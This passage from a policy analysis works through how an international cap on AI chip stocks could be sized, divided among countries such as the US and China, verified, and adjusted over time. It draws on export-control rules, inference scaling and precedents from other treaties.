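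Checks on monitored chips also do nothing about undeclared chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect enforcement against these to fail first as forbidden work comes to need less computing. They note that Epoch AI traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million H100e to the companies that owned them, but had located the facilities for only 15% of the total. Epoch AI used public sources and looked only for large sites, so governments could do much better. A lower cap wouldn't help find the missing chips, but a complete register of new chips would keep the number missing from growing.

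Governments would have to accept the inspectors too. Hsiao (2026) reports in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* that President Trump rejected a slowdown in September, and that the executive who had proposed one conceded that a verifiable US-China limit may not be achievable.

Some rules on how computing is used need less detailed checks. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the US government could require AI companies to use, for example, at least 70% of their computing to serve outside customers and 25% for safety work whose code and results they publish. Auditors inside the companies would check these percentages, and the government would adjust them as it measured how fast capabilities were improving.

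Those two minimums leave 5% for everything else. The five leading developers used 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025, and 5% of that is about 300,000. Those chips could reach 5 × 10^26 FLOP in about seven weeks. If the developers had twice as many chips, it would take half as long. A rule based on shares therefore becomes looser as the stock grows, unless the government keeps tightening it.

### When permitted use is itself the risk

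So far, the danger has come from chips that leave permitted work. But more computing per answer can also make an existing model more capable, as reasoning models show. Ord offers a rule of thumb for comparing this with training:

effective training computing = actual training computing × (increase in computing per answer)^0.7

A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses 10,000 times as much computing per answer would perform roughly like one trained with 10^27. OpenAI's o3 model has used about 10,000 times as much computing as the company's smallest reasoning model. The rule is only approximate, and extra computing helps most with long tasks and tasks with easily checked answers, such as mathematics and programming. Ord also notes that many methods stop benefiting from more computing at some point, although developers keep finding ways past that limit.

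A stock cap can't prevent a model from giving answers that take 10,000 times as much computing as a 300-token chatbot reply. Such an answer is about 3 million tokens long, and one H100e could write it in 83 minutes at the running example's 600 tokens a second. A million such answers a day would occupy about 58,000 H100e, roughly 0.1% of the baseline stock.

Training limits don't cover inference either. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU's threshold, a US one since revoked and the UK's emerging rules all impose obligations on training but none on inference. The paper also rates 20 ways of governing inference, from monitoring to enforcement. Companies already use the underlying technology for 15, but the paper rates none as adequate against a capable government that runs the models itself.

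Developers can also use more computing per answer to train better models. Ord describes a cycle in which developers give a model extra computing, train a new model to produce the improved answers directly, and repeat the process with the new model. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go this way. It is less clear whether the cycle works for general reasoning, because many tasks lack an outcome as clear as winning a game.

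The draft by Scher and colleagues is meant to avoid the problem by stopping development before running a model becomes dangerous. They judged that, as of August 2025, existing models didn't obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence very much. That judgment now looks doubtful. Chan and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that AI did 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. Scher and colleagues also say that verifying that nobody is training a new model is much easier than verifying that nobody is using an existing one for dangerous research.

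If permitted inference carries this risk, a cap that exactly matches demand isn't safe, and demand is the wrong basis for setting it. The 40-step agent in the demand forecast writes about 130 times as many tokens as the chatbot. By Ord's rule, if all of that were useful reasoning, it would be worth about 30 times as much training compute. Much of it is probably routine work, so the real gain is smaller. But a cap based on the forecast would rise with every one of those tokens, including any that make the model more dangerous.

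The parties would have to start by deciding how much of the dangerous work they could tolerate. If they wanted no more than 100,000 automated AI researchers, about 4,300 H100e would be enough to run them, at an estimated 23 researchers per H100e. That is less than 0.01% of the baseline stock. A cap that low would end nearly all ordinary use of AI, including uses unrelated to the risk, such as translation and medical work.

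Limits on particular models or tasks would restrict ordinary users much less than a chip cap would. Lifland and colleagues suggest letting companies automate AI research only with models that finished training some time earlier, perhaps nine months. Auditors would then have to recognize when a model is doing AI research, which would be hard because much of that work looks like ordinary programming.

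## Setting the headroom and dividing it between countries

Parties that still want a cap on the whole stock have to choose a headroom, then decide how much of the total each country may hold.

### How long a headroom lasts

In the running example, permitted uses need the whole existing stock on the first day. If that need multiplies by *r* each year, a cap with headroom *H* binds after

years until the cap binds = ln *H* / ln *r*

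where ln is the natural logarithm. For the three growth cases, this gives:

| Headroom | Required stock grows 1.3 times a year | 2.5 times a year | 4 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.6 years | 9 months | 6 months |
| 4 | 5.3 years | 18 months | 1 year |
| 10 | 8.8 years | 2.5 years | 20 months |

At 2.5-fold growth, each doubling of the headroom adds nine months but takes more chips than the last. Going from a headroom of 2 to 4 allows another 100 million H100e, and going from 4 to 8 allows another 200 million.

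When growth is slow, small changes in *r* greatly affect how long the headroom lasts. Using the more exact value of 4/3 a year in the low case shortens that time from 2.6 years to 2.4. If a tight cap slowed the arrival of better hardware, so that the required stock grew 1.8-fold a year, a headroom of 2 would last only 14 months.

The time is also shorter if buyers are already short of chips when the cap begins. In general,

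years until the cap binds = ln(cap / required stock at the start) / ln *r*

If demand already exceeds existing supply by 30%, which is roughly the upper estimate for the 2026 shortage, a headroom of 2 lasts less than six months in the middle case.

A mistake in the starting count has a similar effect. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports an Epoch AI estimate that the largest data centers, with about 12 million H100e, had 27% of the world's deployed computing in July 2026. That implies a total of 44 million H100e, which would grow to about 64 million by the end of the year at 2.5-fold annual growth. A cap of 100 million would then have a headroom of 1.6 and last about six months in the middle case. The 12 million may include sites still under construction, so 64 million is probably too high, but the running example's 50 million could be somewhat low.

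### Weighing shortage against slack

The formula gives a date for one growth rate, but the parties don't know the growth rate. The newsvendor rule is inventory theory's standard rule for this kind of problem. A newspaper seller has to buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. The seller loses money on any papers left over and misses sales if they run out. The economist Francis Edgeworth used similar reasoning in 1888 to work out how much cash a bank should hold.

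Raising a cap by one chip helps if the required stock turns out to be above the cap, and does harm if it turns out to be below. It is worth raising the cap until the two expected effects are equal:

chance of shortage × cost per missing chip = chance of slack × cost per spare chip

Since the two chances add up to 1, the best cap is the one for which

chance that the required stock stays below the cap = shortage cost / (shortage cost + slack cost)

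In the middle growth case, the median requirement after two years is 313 million H100e, and a forecast made with good data has an error factor of 2, as given earlier. Suppose the parties consider a missing chip three times as bad as a spare one.

1. The required stock should stay below the cap with a chance of 3 / (3 + 1) = 75%.
2. On a bell curve, the 75% point lies 0.674 standard deviations above the middle.
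3. One standard deviation is a factor of 2, so the cap should be 2^0.674 = 1.6 times the median.
4. The cap is 313 × 1.6 = 500 million H100e.

If a spare chip is instead three times as bad as a missing one, the cap should be at the 25% point. That is 313 / 1.6, or about 195 million.

| Shortage cost : slack cost | Chance that the cap is enough | Cap with an error factor of 2 (million H100e) | Cap with an error factor of 3 (million H100e) |
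|---|---|---|---|
| 9 : 1 | 90% | 760 | 1,280 |
| 3 : 1 | 75% | 500 | 655 |
| 1 : 1 | 50% | 313 | 313 |
| 1 : 3 | 25% | 195 | 150 |
| 1 : 9 | 10% | 130 | 77 |
| 1 : 99 | 1% | 62 | 24 |

Greater uncertainty moves the cap further from the median, upward for parties that mainly fear shortage and downward for those that mainly fear slack. The last figure in the table is below the 50 million chips that already exist, so a party with those views would want to destroy half of them.

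Most of these caps would not bind at first. In the middle case, a cap of 500 million (a headroom of 10) would take two and a half years to bind, and even a cap of 195 million would take a year and a half. Until then, chip supply and what buyers will pay would limit the stock, and the cap would serve mainly as a commitment about later years.

The median matters at least as much as the weights. The low growth case has a median of 89 million after two years, and with an error factor of 2 the same two weightings give caps of 142 million and 56 million. So a party that fears shortage but expects slow growth would propose a lower cap than a party that fears slack but expects the middle case. An error factor of 2 around 313 million implies only about a 4% chance that the requirement will be 89 million or lower. That seems too small, because the low case has better evidence for its token growth than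 the other two.

### Where the newsvendor rule breaks down

Unlike a newspaper seller's losses, the harm from setting a chip cap too high or too low probably isn't proportional to the size of the error. The lost surplus from a small shortfall grows roughly with its square. If the harm from slack grew the same way and the parties weighted the two equally, the best cap would be the average requirement instead of the median. A few outcomes with very high demand raise that average to about 400 million H100e with an error factor of 2 and 570 million with a factor of 3.

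The risk from spare chips is harder to describe. Half a million spare chips could repeat the largest known training run in a month, and more chips would mainly allow larger runs. If some amount of computing is enough to build a catastrophically dangerous system, each additional spare chip adds almost no risk until the spare stock nears that amount, and then adds a great deal.

An expected-value calculation can include a catastrophe, but its result depends on probabilities that nobody can measure. Suppose a catastrophe would cost a century of world output, or roughly $11,000 trillion, and each missing chip costs $20,000 a year, close to one of the earlier shadow prices. If 100 million spare H100e raised the chance of catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point a year, each spare chip would have an expected cost of $110,000 a year, and the best cap would be about 155 million. If they raised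 it by a hundredth of a point, the expected cost would be $11,000 and the best cap about 405 million. No existing evidence could distinguish these two cases, and some people would reject putting a price on extinction at all.

The parties would also disagree about the weights. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable and point out that societies take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. A government that shared their view might choose a weighting near the bottom of the table, while one that doubted the danger, or whose companies earned a lot from selling inference, might choose a weighting near the top. Each would have a reason to exaggerate, because a more extreme opening figure would move any compromise closer to the weighting it wanted.

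The error factors come from a handful of past forecasts and an analogy with the costs of other technologies, so the bell curve is a guess. A newspaper seller can improve a bad guess after a few weeks of sales, but the parties to a treaty would see only one outcome for each forecast. Under a binding cap, they wouldn't see even that outcome clearly, because unserved demand leaves few records. The parties can still use the newsvendor rule to see how much of a disagreement comes from the forecast and how much from the weights, but they can't use it to determine the right number.

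### Reserve margins in electricity

Electricity planners deal with a similar problem, since power is expensive to store and a shortage is much worse than a surplus. They arrange for more generating capacity than they expect to need, and measure the excess as a reserve margin:

reserve margin = (available capacity − expected peak demand) / expected peak demand

Electricity planners in much of North America try to limit supply shortfalls to about one day in ten years, which usually takes around 15% more capacity than expected peak demand.

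A margin that small would be nearly useless for chips, because forecasts of chip demand are much less accurate. If the error in a forecast of peak electricity demand has a standard deviation of 5%, a margin of 8% covers demand in 95% of cases. To cover 95% of cases for chips after two years, the margin over the median forecast must be about 210% with an error factor of 2, and about 510% with a factor of 3. In the middle case, those margins give caps of about 1 billion and 1.9 billion H100e.

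Excess power plants also mainly waste money, whereas excess chips could be used for what the agreement forbids. But two practices of grid operators might still work for chips. Operators keep some plants idle until they are needed, and the parties could likewise keep some chips sealed and switched off under inspection, though a country that left the agreement could switch them on. Some factories also pay less for power in return for accepting cuts during a shortage. Users whose agents' work can wait until night could make a similar deal, which would leave more capacity for urgent work at busy hours and lower the required stock.

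### Starting from a safety ceiling

The parties could first decide how large a stock they consider safe, then serve as much demand as fits within it, instead of forecasting demand. Scher and colleagues reason this way about training, though not about the chip stock. Nobody knows how much training would produce a particularly dangerous system, and they think a limit that is too high would do far more harm than one that is too low, so they recommend a conservative limit. They also expect models trained at the limit to become more capable over time as algorithms and data improve. For the same reason, the largest safe chip stock would probably shrink as methods improved, even while demand grew.

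The earlier formula for the largest stock that couldn't finish a forbidden run in a given time offers one way to calculate a safety ceiling. The time is now the warning that the other parties want if the country with the most chips leaves, and they divide the result by that country's share of the world stock. If the largest holder has 72% of the stock and the parties want a year's warning, the world ceiling is:

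| Training assumed to be dangerous | Multiple of Grok 4's estimated training | World ceiling (million H100e) | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^29 FLOP | 200 | 11 | 0.2 |
| 10^30 FLOP | 2,000 | 110 | 2.2 |
| 10^31 FLOP | 20,000 | 1,100 | 22 |

These thresholds are illustrative, and they vary too widely to determine a cap. Depending on the row, a cap would require the parties to destroy most existing chips, allow the stock to double, or hardly restrict it for years. The calculation also leaves out better algorithms and research by AI systems, both of which would lower the ceiling.

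Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models response time more directly, using two countries that both pause development when one is six months behind. If the follower secretly resumes early in the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up. But computing keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so after two years it would need only 5.7 months. With less time to respond, the countries have to spend more on monitoring to deter cheating. In the main example, monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth once the response time falls below 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause.

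Gan doesn't propose a stock cap, but the example implies one. Computing grows about ninefold in 18.9 months, so a cap with a headroom of 9 would keep the response time above the critical length. Gan finds that halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, equivalent to a headroom of about 39. Verified safety research by both countries extends it to 25.5 months, a headroom of about 19. If monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement would fail from the start, even with a headroom of 1. The model uses invented values for what each country stands to gain and lose, so these headrooms are not estimates. But it suggests that cheaper verification could allow more headroom for inference than a better demand forecast.

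### When no cap satisfies both aims

A cap can serve permitted users and keep the stock safe only if the stock those users need is below the safety ceiling. If 10^29 FLOP is dangerous, the ceiling is 11 million H100e and permitted uses already need 50 million, so no cap can do both. If the danger begins at 10^30 FLOP, a cap of 110 million H100e can do both at first. Permitted uses would outgrow that cap after about ten months in the middle growth case and nearly three years in the low case.

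At that point the parties would have to choose between a shortage and a larger risk. A compromise between the two numbers might fail at both aims. For example, a cap of 30 million H100e would take 20 million away from permitted users and still be almost three times an 11 million ceiling.

Governments could also try to raise the ceiling through better checks on use, but this gets harder once dangerous models exist. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), they would then need to detect prohibited work among ordinary requests or verify that chips run only approved models. They would also have to monitor any cluster that could run a dangerous model, even a small one. The paper concludes that containing such models might be prohibitively difficult and that not training them would cost far less. Since a few thousand H100e could run 100,000 automated researchers, any headroom large enough for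 ordinary use would then be too large to be safe.

### Who has the chips now

The total also has to be divided between countries. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which uses customs records and production data, 72% of the world's AI computing since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Dividing 50 million H100e in the same proportions would give the United States 36 million, China 5 million and everyone else 9 million.

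The American share is rising, and it was 78% of new computing in the first half of 2026 (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). The same article puts China at about 18% of the world's chips by number. Chinese companies rely more on slower chips, so counting chips instead of H100e would nearly double China's apparent share.

Smuggling makes the Chinese figure uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of China's total. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) puts the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts, or about 1.4 million H100e at 1.1 kilowatts each.

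Customs data alone couldn't verify a country's declaration, because trading partners' records can differ widely. Nanos and colleagues show that China reports 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China. Much of that gap arises because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it shipped them. Some of the servers are also ordinary ones without AI chips.

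### Four ways to divide the total

Suppose that the world cap is 100 million H100e. The numbers in parentheses compare each allowance with what the country or group has now.

| Rule | United States (million H100e) | China (million H100e) | Everyone else (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing stock | 72 (2 times) | 10 (2 times) | 18 (2 times) |
| Equal ceilings for the US and China | 41 (1.1 times) | 41 (8 times) | 18 (2 times) |
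| Economic output | 26 (0.7 times) | 17 (3.4 times) | 57 (6 times) |
| Population | 4 (0.1 times) | 17 (3.4 times) | 79 (9 times) |

**Existing stock.** Basing each country's cap on the chips it already has is the easiest rule to start with, because nobody has to give up chips. But it makes the American lead permanent and rewards whoever buys the most before the count. China would also gain by declaring its smuggled chips, since each one would raise its cap. That could help inspectors, but the United States would have to accept a larger Chinese allowance because export rules were broken.

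Earlier treaties have set unequal shares. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships of the United States, Britain and Japan in the ratio 5:5:3, not far from the balance at the time. Japan came to resent its smaller share and left the treaty at the end of 1936. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, based countries' limits on their past use but gave developing countries with low use ten extra years to comply. A chip agreement could make a similar allowance for countries that have hardly any chips.

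The United States tried to set national limits on its own in its January 2025 export rule, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) notes that allies in the middle tier were among the rule's critics. The next administration abandoned it in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect. These allies had no part in setting their limits, so a negotiated division might do better, but the episode suggests that even friendly governments dislike low caps.

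**Equal ceilings** are simple, and neither side has to accept a lower status. If the common ceiling were the current American stock of 36 million H100e, China could increase its stock about sevenfold, while the United States could not add to its own. If everyone else stayed at 9 million, the world total would reach 81 million. That is a headroom of 1.6, which only China could use.

China couldn't fill such an allowance by itself. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Foreign suppliers would therefore have to fill most of the gap of 31 million H100e, and the United States has allowed far smaller sales. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the US policy institute IFP, describes a January 2026 US rule that limited exports of certain chips to half the volume shipped to US customers. IFP estimates that the rule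 could permit up to a million H200s, each equal to one H100e. At a million a year, China would need 31 years to reach the ceiling. But only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November, according to Grunewald's *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026).

A binding cap would weaken one American objection to selling AI chips to China. IFP calculates that while factories are at full capacity, US customers lose 1.7 times as much computing power in newer chips for each H200 made for China. But if the United States had already reached its cap, its companies could buy new chips only to replace old ones, so they would lose much less.

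Equal ceilings would make cheating more dangerous because the largest country would have less warning about its closest rival. In Gan's model, a follower with as much computing as the leader, but still six months behind, catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Because 4.4 months is below the critical 6.9, the main example's agreement would not hold. But an equal division would also lower the largest country's share, which would give the rest of the world more warning about that country. If that share fell from 72% to 41%, the safety ceiling for a 10^30 FLOP run would rise from 110 million H100e to about 190 million.

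Dividing chips by population would give every country the same number per person, so most of the new chips would go to countries where few people can afford much inference yet. It would also force the United States to give up nearly 90% of its stock, so it is unlikely to be adopted as a rule for where chips are located. It is more plausible as a rule for dividing a small part of the growth. If 10 million of the 50 million added H100e went to countries outside the United States and China in proportion to population, their combined stock would still roughly double.

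Economic output is a rough stand-in for demand, since it reflects what people can pay. Measured demand would be better in principle, but the available token counts aren't good enough. China reportedly uses about half of the world's tokens, which is hard to reconcile with its 10% share of computing. A rule based on token counts would also give every country a reason to inflate them, which a government could do cheaply by running a small model on pointless work.

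The most workable starting point seems to be giving each country a share in proportion to its existing chip stock, with part of the growth set aside for countries with few chips. China would probably refuse to make those shares permanent, and the parties would need a way to narrow the gap between countries later.

### Chips in one country, users in another

A national cap on chips doesn't limit how much inference people in that country can use, because their requests can run on chips anywhere with a good enough connection. People in most countries already depend on computers abroad. The World Bank estimates that the United States accounts for 87% of the world's cloud computing exports, while low-income countries had less than 0.1% of the capacity in shared commercial data centers in June 2025.

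Chinese companies remotely use chips in other countries on a large scale. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, describes a Shanghai start-up that used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center, and a $1.2 billion deal between Tencent and a Japanese cloud provider for 15,000 more. Both were legal at the time. Counting such access, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* concludes that China can use about an eighth of the world's computing power. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together make up almost half of what Chinese companies use.

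The parties would have to decide whose ceiling a rented chip counts toward. Megaspeed, a nominally Singaporean company, bought Nvidia servers, installed them in Southeast Asia and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Those chips would count toward the host countries' ceilings if the parties went by location, Singapore's if they went by the owner's headquarters, and China's if they went by the customer. Nanos and colleagues add that Chinese companies may legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad. A chip in such a data center would be American by location but Chinese by headquarters and customer.

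Elsewhere in the industry, too, a country's count depends on whether activities are assigned by company headquarters or by location. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, find that Swiss companies hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while four activities take place in Vietnam. Liu and Turobov caution that neither a company's headquarters nor an activity's location proves that a government controls the activity.

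For safety, location seems the best test. If the agreement collapsed, the host government could seize the chips or cut their power, and a foreign customer would lose access. For demand, what matters is who uses the chips. Suppose that 100 million H100e sit where the existing-stock rule puts them, but people's use follows economic output:

| | Chips held (million H100e) | Chips needed (million H100e) | Service sold or bought abroad |
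|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72 | 26 | Sells 46 |
| China | 10 | 17 | Buys 7 |
| Everyone else | 18 | 57 | Buys 39 |

An unequal division of chips could therefore still serve every country if cloud access were open, but the United States would have to sell computing equal to almost the whole starting stock. Without that access, the United States would have 46 million H100e to spare under the same cap, while China and the rest of the world would be short by that amount.

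Cloud access also creates a risk for the other side, because renters can use foreign chips for training as well as inference. An agreement that counted chips only by location would therefore need checks on what renters were doing. Tan describes how renters could hide training, for example by using shell companies or by spreading a run over several data centers. Counting rented chips toward the renter's ceiling as well as the host's would limit this risk, but it would depend on cloud companies knowing who their renters really are.

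American policy has been moving away from open access. In November 2026, BIS, the US export-control agency, issued a rule to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions by renting computing abroad (BIS 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. Exporters need a license if they know that chips will go to a data center that provides more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. That threshold equals only about 760 H100s or 200 GB300s. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia then told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that data centers with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips.

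A Chinese government that had watched this happen would have little reason to accept a low ceiling in exchange for the right to rent American chips. It would want either more chips at home or a guarantee of access that a later US administration couldn't easily withdraw.

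## Fixed caps, scheduled increases and caps that respond to demand

A cap that is the right size at first will soon be too low if permitted uses keep needing more chips. The parties therefore have to agree on how the cap will change as well as its starting level. The table gives formulas for five possible rules, where *C*(*t*) is the cap in year *t* and *C*₀ is the initial cap.

| Rule | Formula | What the parties must measure, besides the stock |
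|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap | *C*(*t*) = *C*₀ | Nothing |
| Scheduled escalation | *C*(*t*) = *C*₀ × *g*^*t* | Nothing |
| Indexed cap | *C*(*t*) = *C*₀ × *X*(*t*) / *X*(0) | The index *X*, such as chips in use or another country's stock |
| Price trigger | *C*(*t*+1) = *C*(*t*) + *R* if the price passes a set level, otherwise *C*(*t*) | The price of chip time |
| Safety condition | *C*(*t*+1) = *C*(*t*) × *g* if the parties accept the safety evidence, otherwise *C*(*t*) | Whatever they agree to count as evidence |

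Owners can hide chips under any of these rules. A fixed cap or a schedule leaves little else to manipulate after signing, so most gaming happens earlier, when governments argue for forecasts that suit them. An index, a trigger or a safety condition makes the cap depend on something that people can still influence after signing.

### A fixed cap and a rising cap on the same demand

In the running example, permitted uses need 50 million H100e at the start and the cap is 100 million. If the required stock grows 2.5 times a year, a fixed cap binds in nine months. Suppose the cap instead rises 1.5 times a year. It then binds when

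100 × 1.5^*t* = 50 × 2.5^*t*

which gives *t* = ln 2 / ln(2.5 / 1.5) = 1.36 years, or sixteen months. The increases delay the shortage by only seven months. After three years permitted uses need 781 million H100e. The fixed cap covers about 13% of that, and the rising cap, by then 338 million, covers 43%.

If the required stock grows by a factor of only 1.3 a year, it reaches 110 million after three years. The fixed cap is then nearly right, while the rising cap is three times the need. A cap that rises by a factor of 2.5 a year, which would have kept pace in the middle growth case, reaches 1.56 billion, fourteen times the need.

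| Cap as a multiple of the required stock after three years | Need grows 1.3 times a year | 2.5 times a year | 4 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 100 million | 0.9 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Rising 1.5 times a year | 3.1 | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Rising 2.5 times a year | 14 | 2 | 0.5 |

No row works in all three cases. Scheduled increases compound, so a modest error in the forecast growth rate becomes a large error in the cap. The parties could limit this by fixing only the first year or two of increases, but companies planning factories and power plants would want to know the increases further ahead.

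A fixed cap at least fails predictably, because it gets tighter as long as demand grows. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) presents a RAND model of a related problem, in which more people and organizations have a reason to acquire an AI capability as the cost of reproducing it falls. This widens the gap between what they want and what a regime will tolerate. If the same holds for chips, a fixed cap needs stronger enforcement each year to have the same effect.

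### The American schedule of January 2025

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the United States issued in January 2025, had both a fixed cap and scheduled increases. It capped the chips exported to particular countries and companies rather than the world stock.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) put most countries in a middle tier, between close US allies and countries under an arms embargo. Each country in this tier was allowed chips with a combined total processing performance of 790 million in total over 2025 to 2027. That equals 49,901 H100s, according to *The AI Diffusion Framework* by the think tank CSIS. The bureau would normally approve licenses up to the limit and deny them beyond it.

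Companies that met strict security requirements had separate caps, which applied to each company in each country and rose every quarter until the start of 2027.

| Quarter | Ceiling per company per country (H100 equivalents) |
|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 40,000 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 100,000 |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | 270,000 |
| All of 2027 | 320,000 |

The agency set these ceilings to stay about 12 months behind the cluster it thought a developer would need to train the most advanced models. Its forecast of that cluster now looks low. The ceiling for the last quarter of 2027 implies a frontier cluster of about 320,000 H100e at the end of 2026, but the largest data center on Epoch AI's list already has about 700,000. The comparison is rough because a data center isn't the same as a training cluster, but approved companies would probably have fallen further behind than the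 agency intended.

CSIS objected that the caps would shrink as chips improved. By its conversion, the allowance of about 50,000 H100s would cover only about 13,000 GB300s, or fewer than 6,400 of the chips it expected for 2027. But by Epoch's inference index, a GB300 does about 25 times the agent work of an H100, so 13,000 GB300s would do as much as roughly 330,000 H100s, and the cap would have become looser for inference. A country's allowed share of the world's computing power would still have shrunk, since 50,000 H100-equivalents were 0.25% of the total at the end of 2025 and are about 0.1% now.

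The rule also had gaps that a stock cap should avoid. Each buyer could import up to about 1,700 H100-equivalents a year without a license, and CSIS notes that these didn't count toward the country's limit. Every year, thirty buyers could together have added as many chips as the country's entire limit allowed. Chips that owners lost, broke or resold also dropped out of the count, so owners had a reason to report working chips as failed.

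The Bureau of Industry and Security wanted to give companies a predictable three-year plan, but it declined to set numbers beyond 2027 because the technology and the politics were changing too fast, according to its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. It planned to review the allocations every year. Before it could do so, it announced in May 2025, under a new administration, that it would rescind the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that the bureau also told its officers not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement. The episode therefore offers more evidence about the politics of a schedule than about how well one works.

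### Tying the cap to chips in use

An indexed cap can avoid some of the schedule's errors if the index tracks the required stock. For example, the parties could set each year's cap at twice the number of H100e in permitted use a year earlier.

When need grows 1.3 times a year, the cap after three years is 169 million, or 1.5 times the need. In the middle case, the cap binds from the first year, and measured use can't exceed it after that. The formula then doubles the cap each year, to 400 million after three years, which covers 51% of the need. In the high case, the same 400 million covers 13%. This index does better than the 1.5-fold schedule in all three cases, most clearly when demand is low.

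But owners would gain a larger cap by keeping spare chips busy. If they always filled the cap, it would double every year whatever the demand, and in the low case it would reach 3.6 times what was needed. After one year, owners would have to run 35 million H100e that nobody needed, which would cost about $350 billion a year. Falsifying records of chip use would be much cheaper, so the index is only as reliable as the verification of that use.

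Tokens would make a worse index because they are cheap to produce and their number grows faster than the need for chips. In the low growth case, token use quadruples each year, so a cap tied to it would reach 400 million after one year, when permitted uses would need only 65 million. The parties could divide token growth by efficiency growth, but efficiency is the least certain number in the calculation. World economic output would be a poor index because it grows too slowly, by about 3% a year, so a cap tied to it would be almost the same as a fixed one.

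### Tying one country's chips to another's

In January 2026 the United States tied a Chinese allowance to American sales. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), exporters may apply to sell China certain chips no more powerful than roughly the level of Nvidia's H200. The main quantity limit is

shipments of a product to China and Macau ≤ 0.5 × shipments of that product to customers in the United States

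The exporter must also certify that the sales won't delay American orders or take factory capacity from American customers, and a US laboratory must test samples from each shipment. Officials then decide each application separately, so meeting the limit doesn't guarantee a license.

The exporter supplies the sales records on which the index depends, so it has some room to inflate the American figure, for instance by counting chips that a US customer later uses abroad. The limit also applies to one product at a time, so as American buyers move to newer chips, their purchases stop raising the number of H200s that China may buy.

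Shipments never came close to the 50% limit. IFP had estimated that the rule could allow up to a million H200s, but the first deliveries reached mainland China only in August, under case-by-case Chinese import licenses. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each buyer's US allowance was thought to be up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. In November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping these chips to China. According to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Kress gave no reason for the halt, and Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of the chips in the quarter to October 25. At $30,000 a chip, that would be about 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of what IFP thought the rule could allow. The rule appears to remain in force,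 but Nvidia currently has no plans to ship more.

The arrangement included a tariff as well as a quantity. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains that the chips passed through the United States on their way to China so that the US government could collect the 25% tariff.

In a treaty, both sides might want caps indexed to the other's chip stock. If neither country may hold more than the other, neither can add chips first. A cap 10% above the other country's stock avoids that problem, but each purchase then allows the other side a larger one, and both stocks can grow without limit. An index based on a rival's stock therefore needs a ceiling on the total.

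### Releasing extra allowance when the price rises

A price trigger responds to shortage directly. The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, the northeastern US carbon market whose first cap was far too loose, added one in 2014 when it tightened the cap. Bidders could buy extra allowances from a cost containment reserve only if the auction price reached the trigger, which rose from $4 a ton in 2014 to $10 by 2017. The reserve held 5 million allowances in the first year and 10 million in each later year until 2021, when it became 10% of the cap. Bidders bought all of it in 2014 and 2015. In March 2024 they again bought the whole year's reserve, this time in a single auction, and the price still ended slightly above the trigger, at $16.

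A reserve of 10% of the cap would lower the price of chip time only slightly and briefly. Suppose chip time normally costs $10,000 per H100e a year, the price elasticity of demand is 1, and the trigger is twice the normal price. In the middle growth case, with a cap of 100 million H100e, the price reaches the trigger after 18 months, when buyers would want 200 million H100e at the normal price. Releasing the reserve of 10 million lowers the price by 9%, but growing demand pushes it back to the trigger in less than six weeks. To hold the price at the trigger until the end of the third year, the parties would have to release about 290 million H100e, almost three times the original cap.

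A small reserve only smooths short disturbances, while an unlimited one effectively removes the cap above a certain price. A larger but limited reserve could be useful if the parties treated it as a fixed amount of insurance against underestimating demand.

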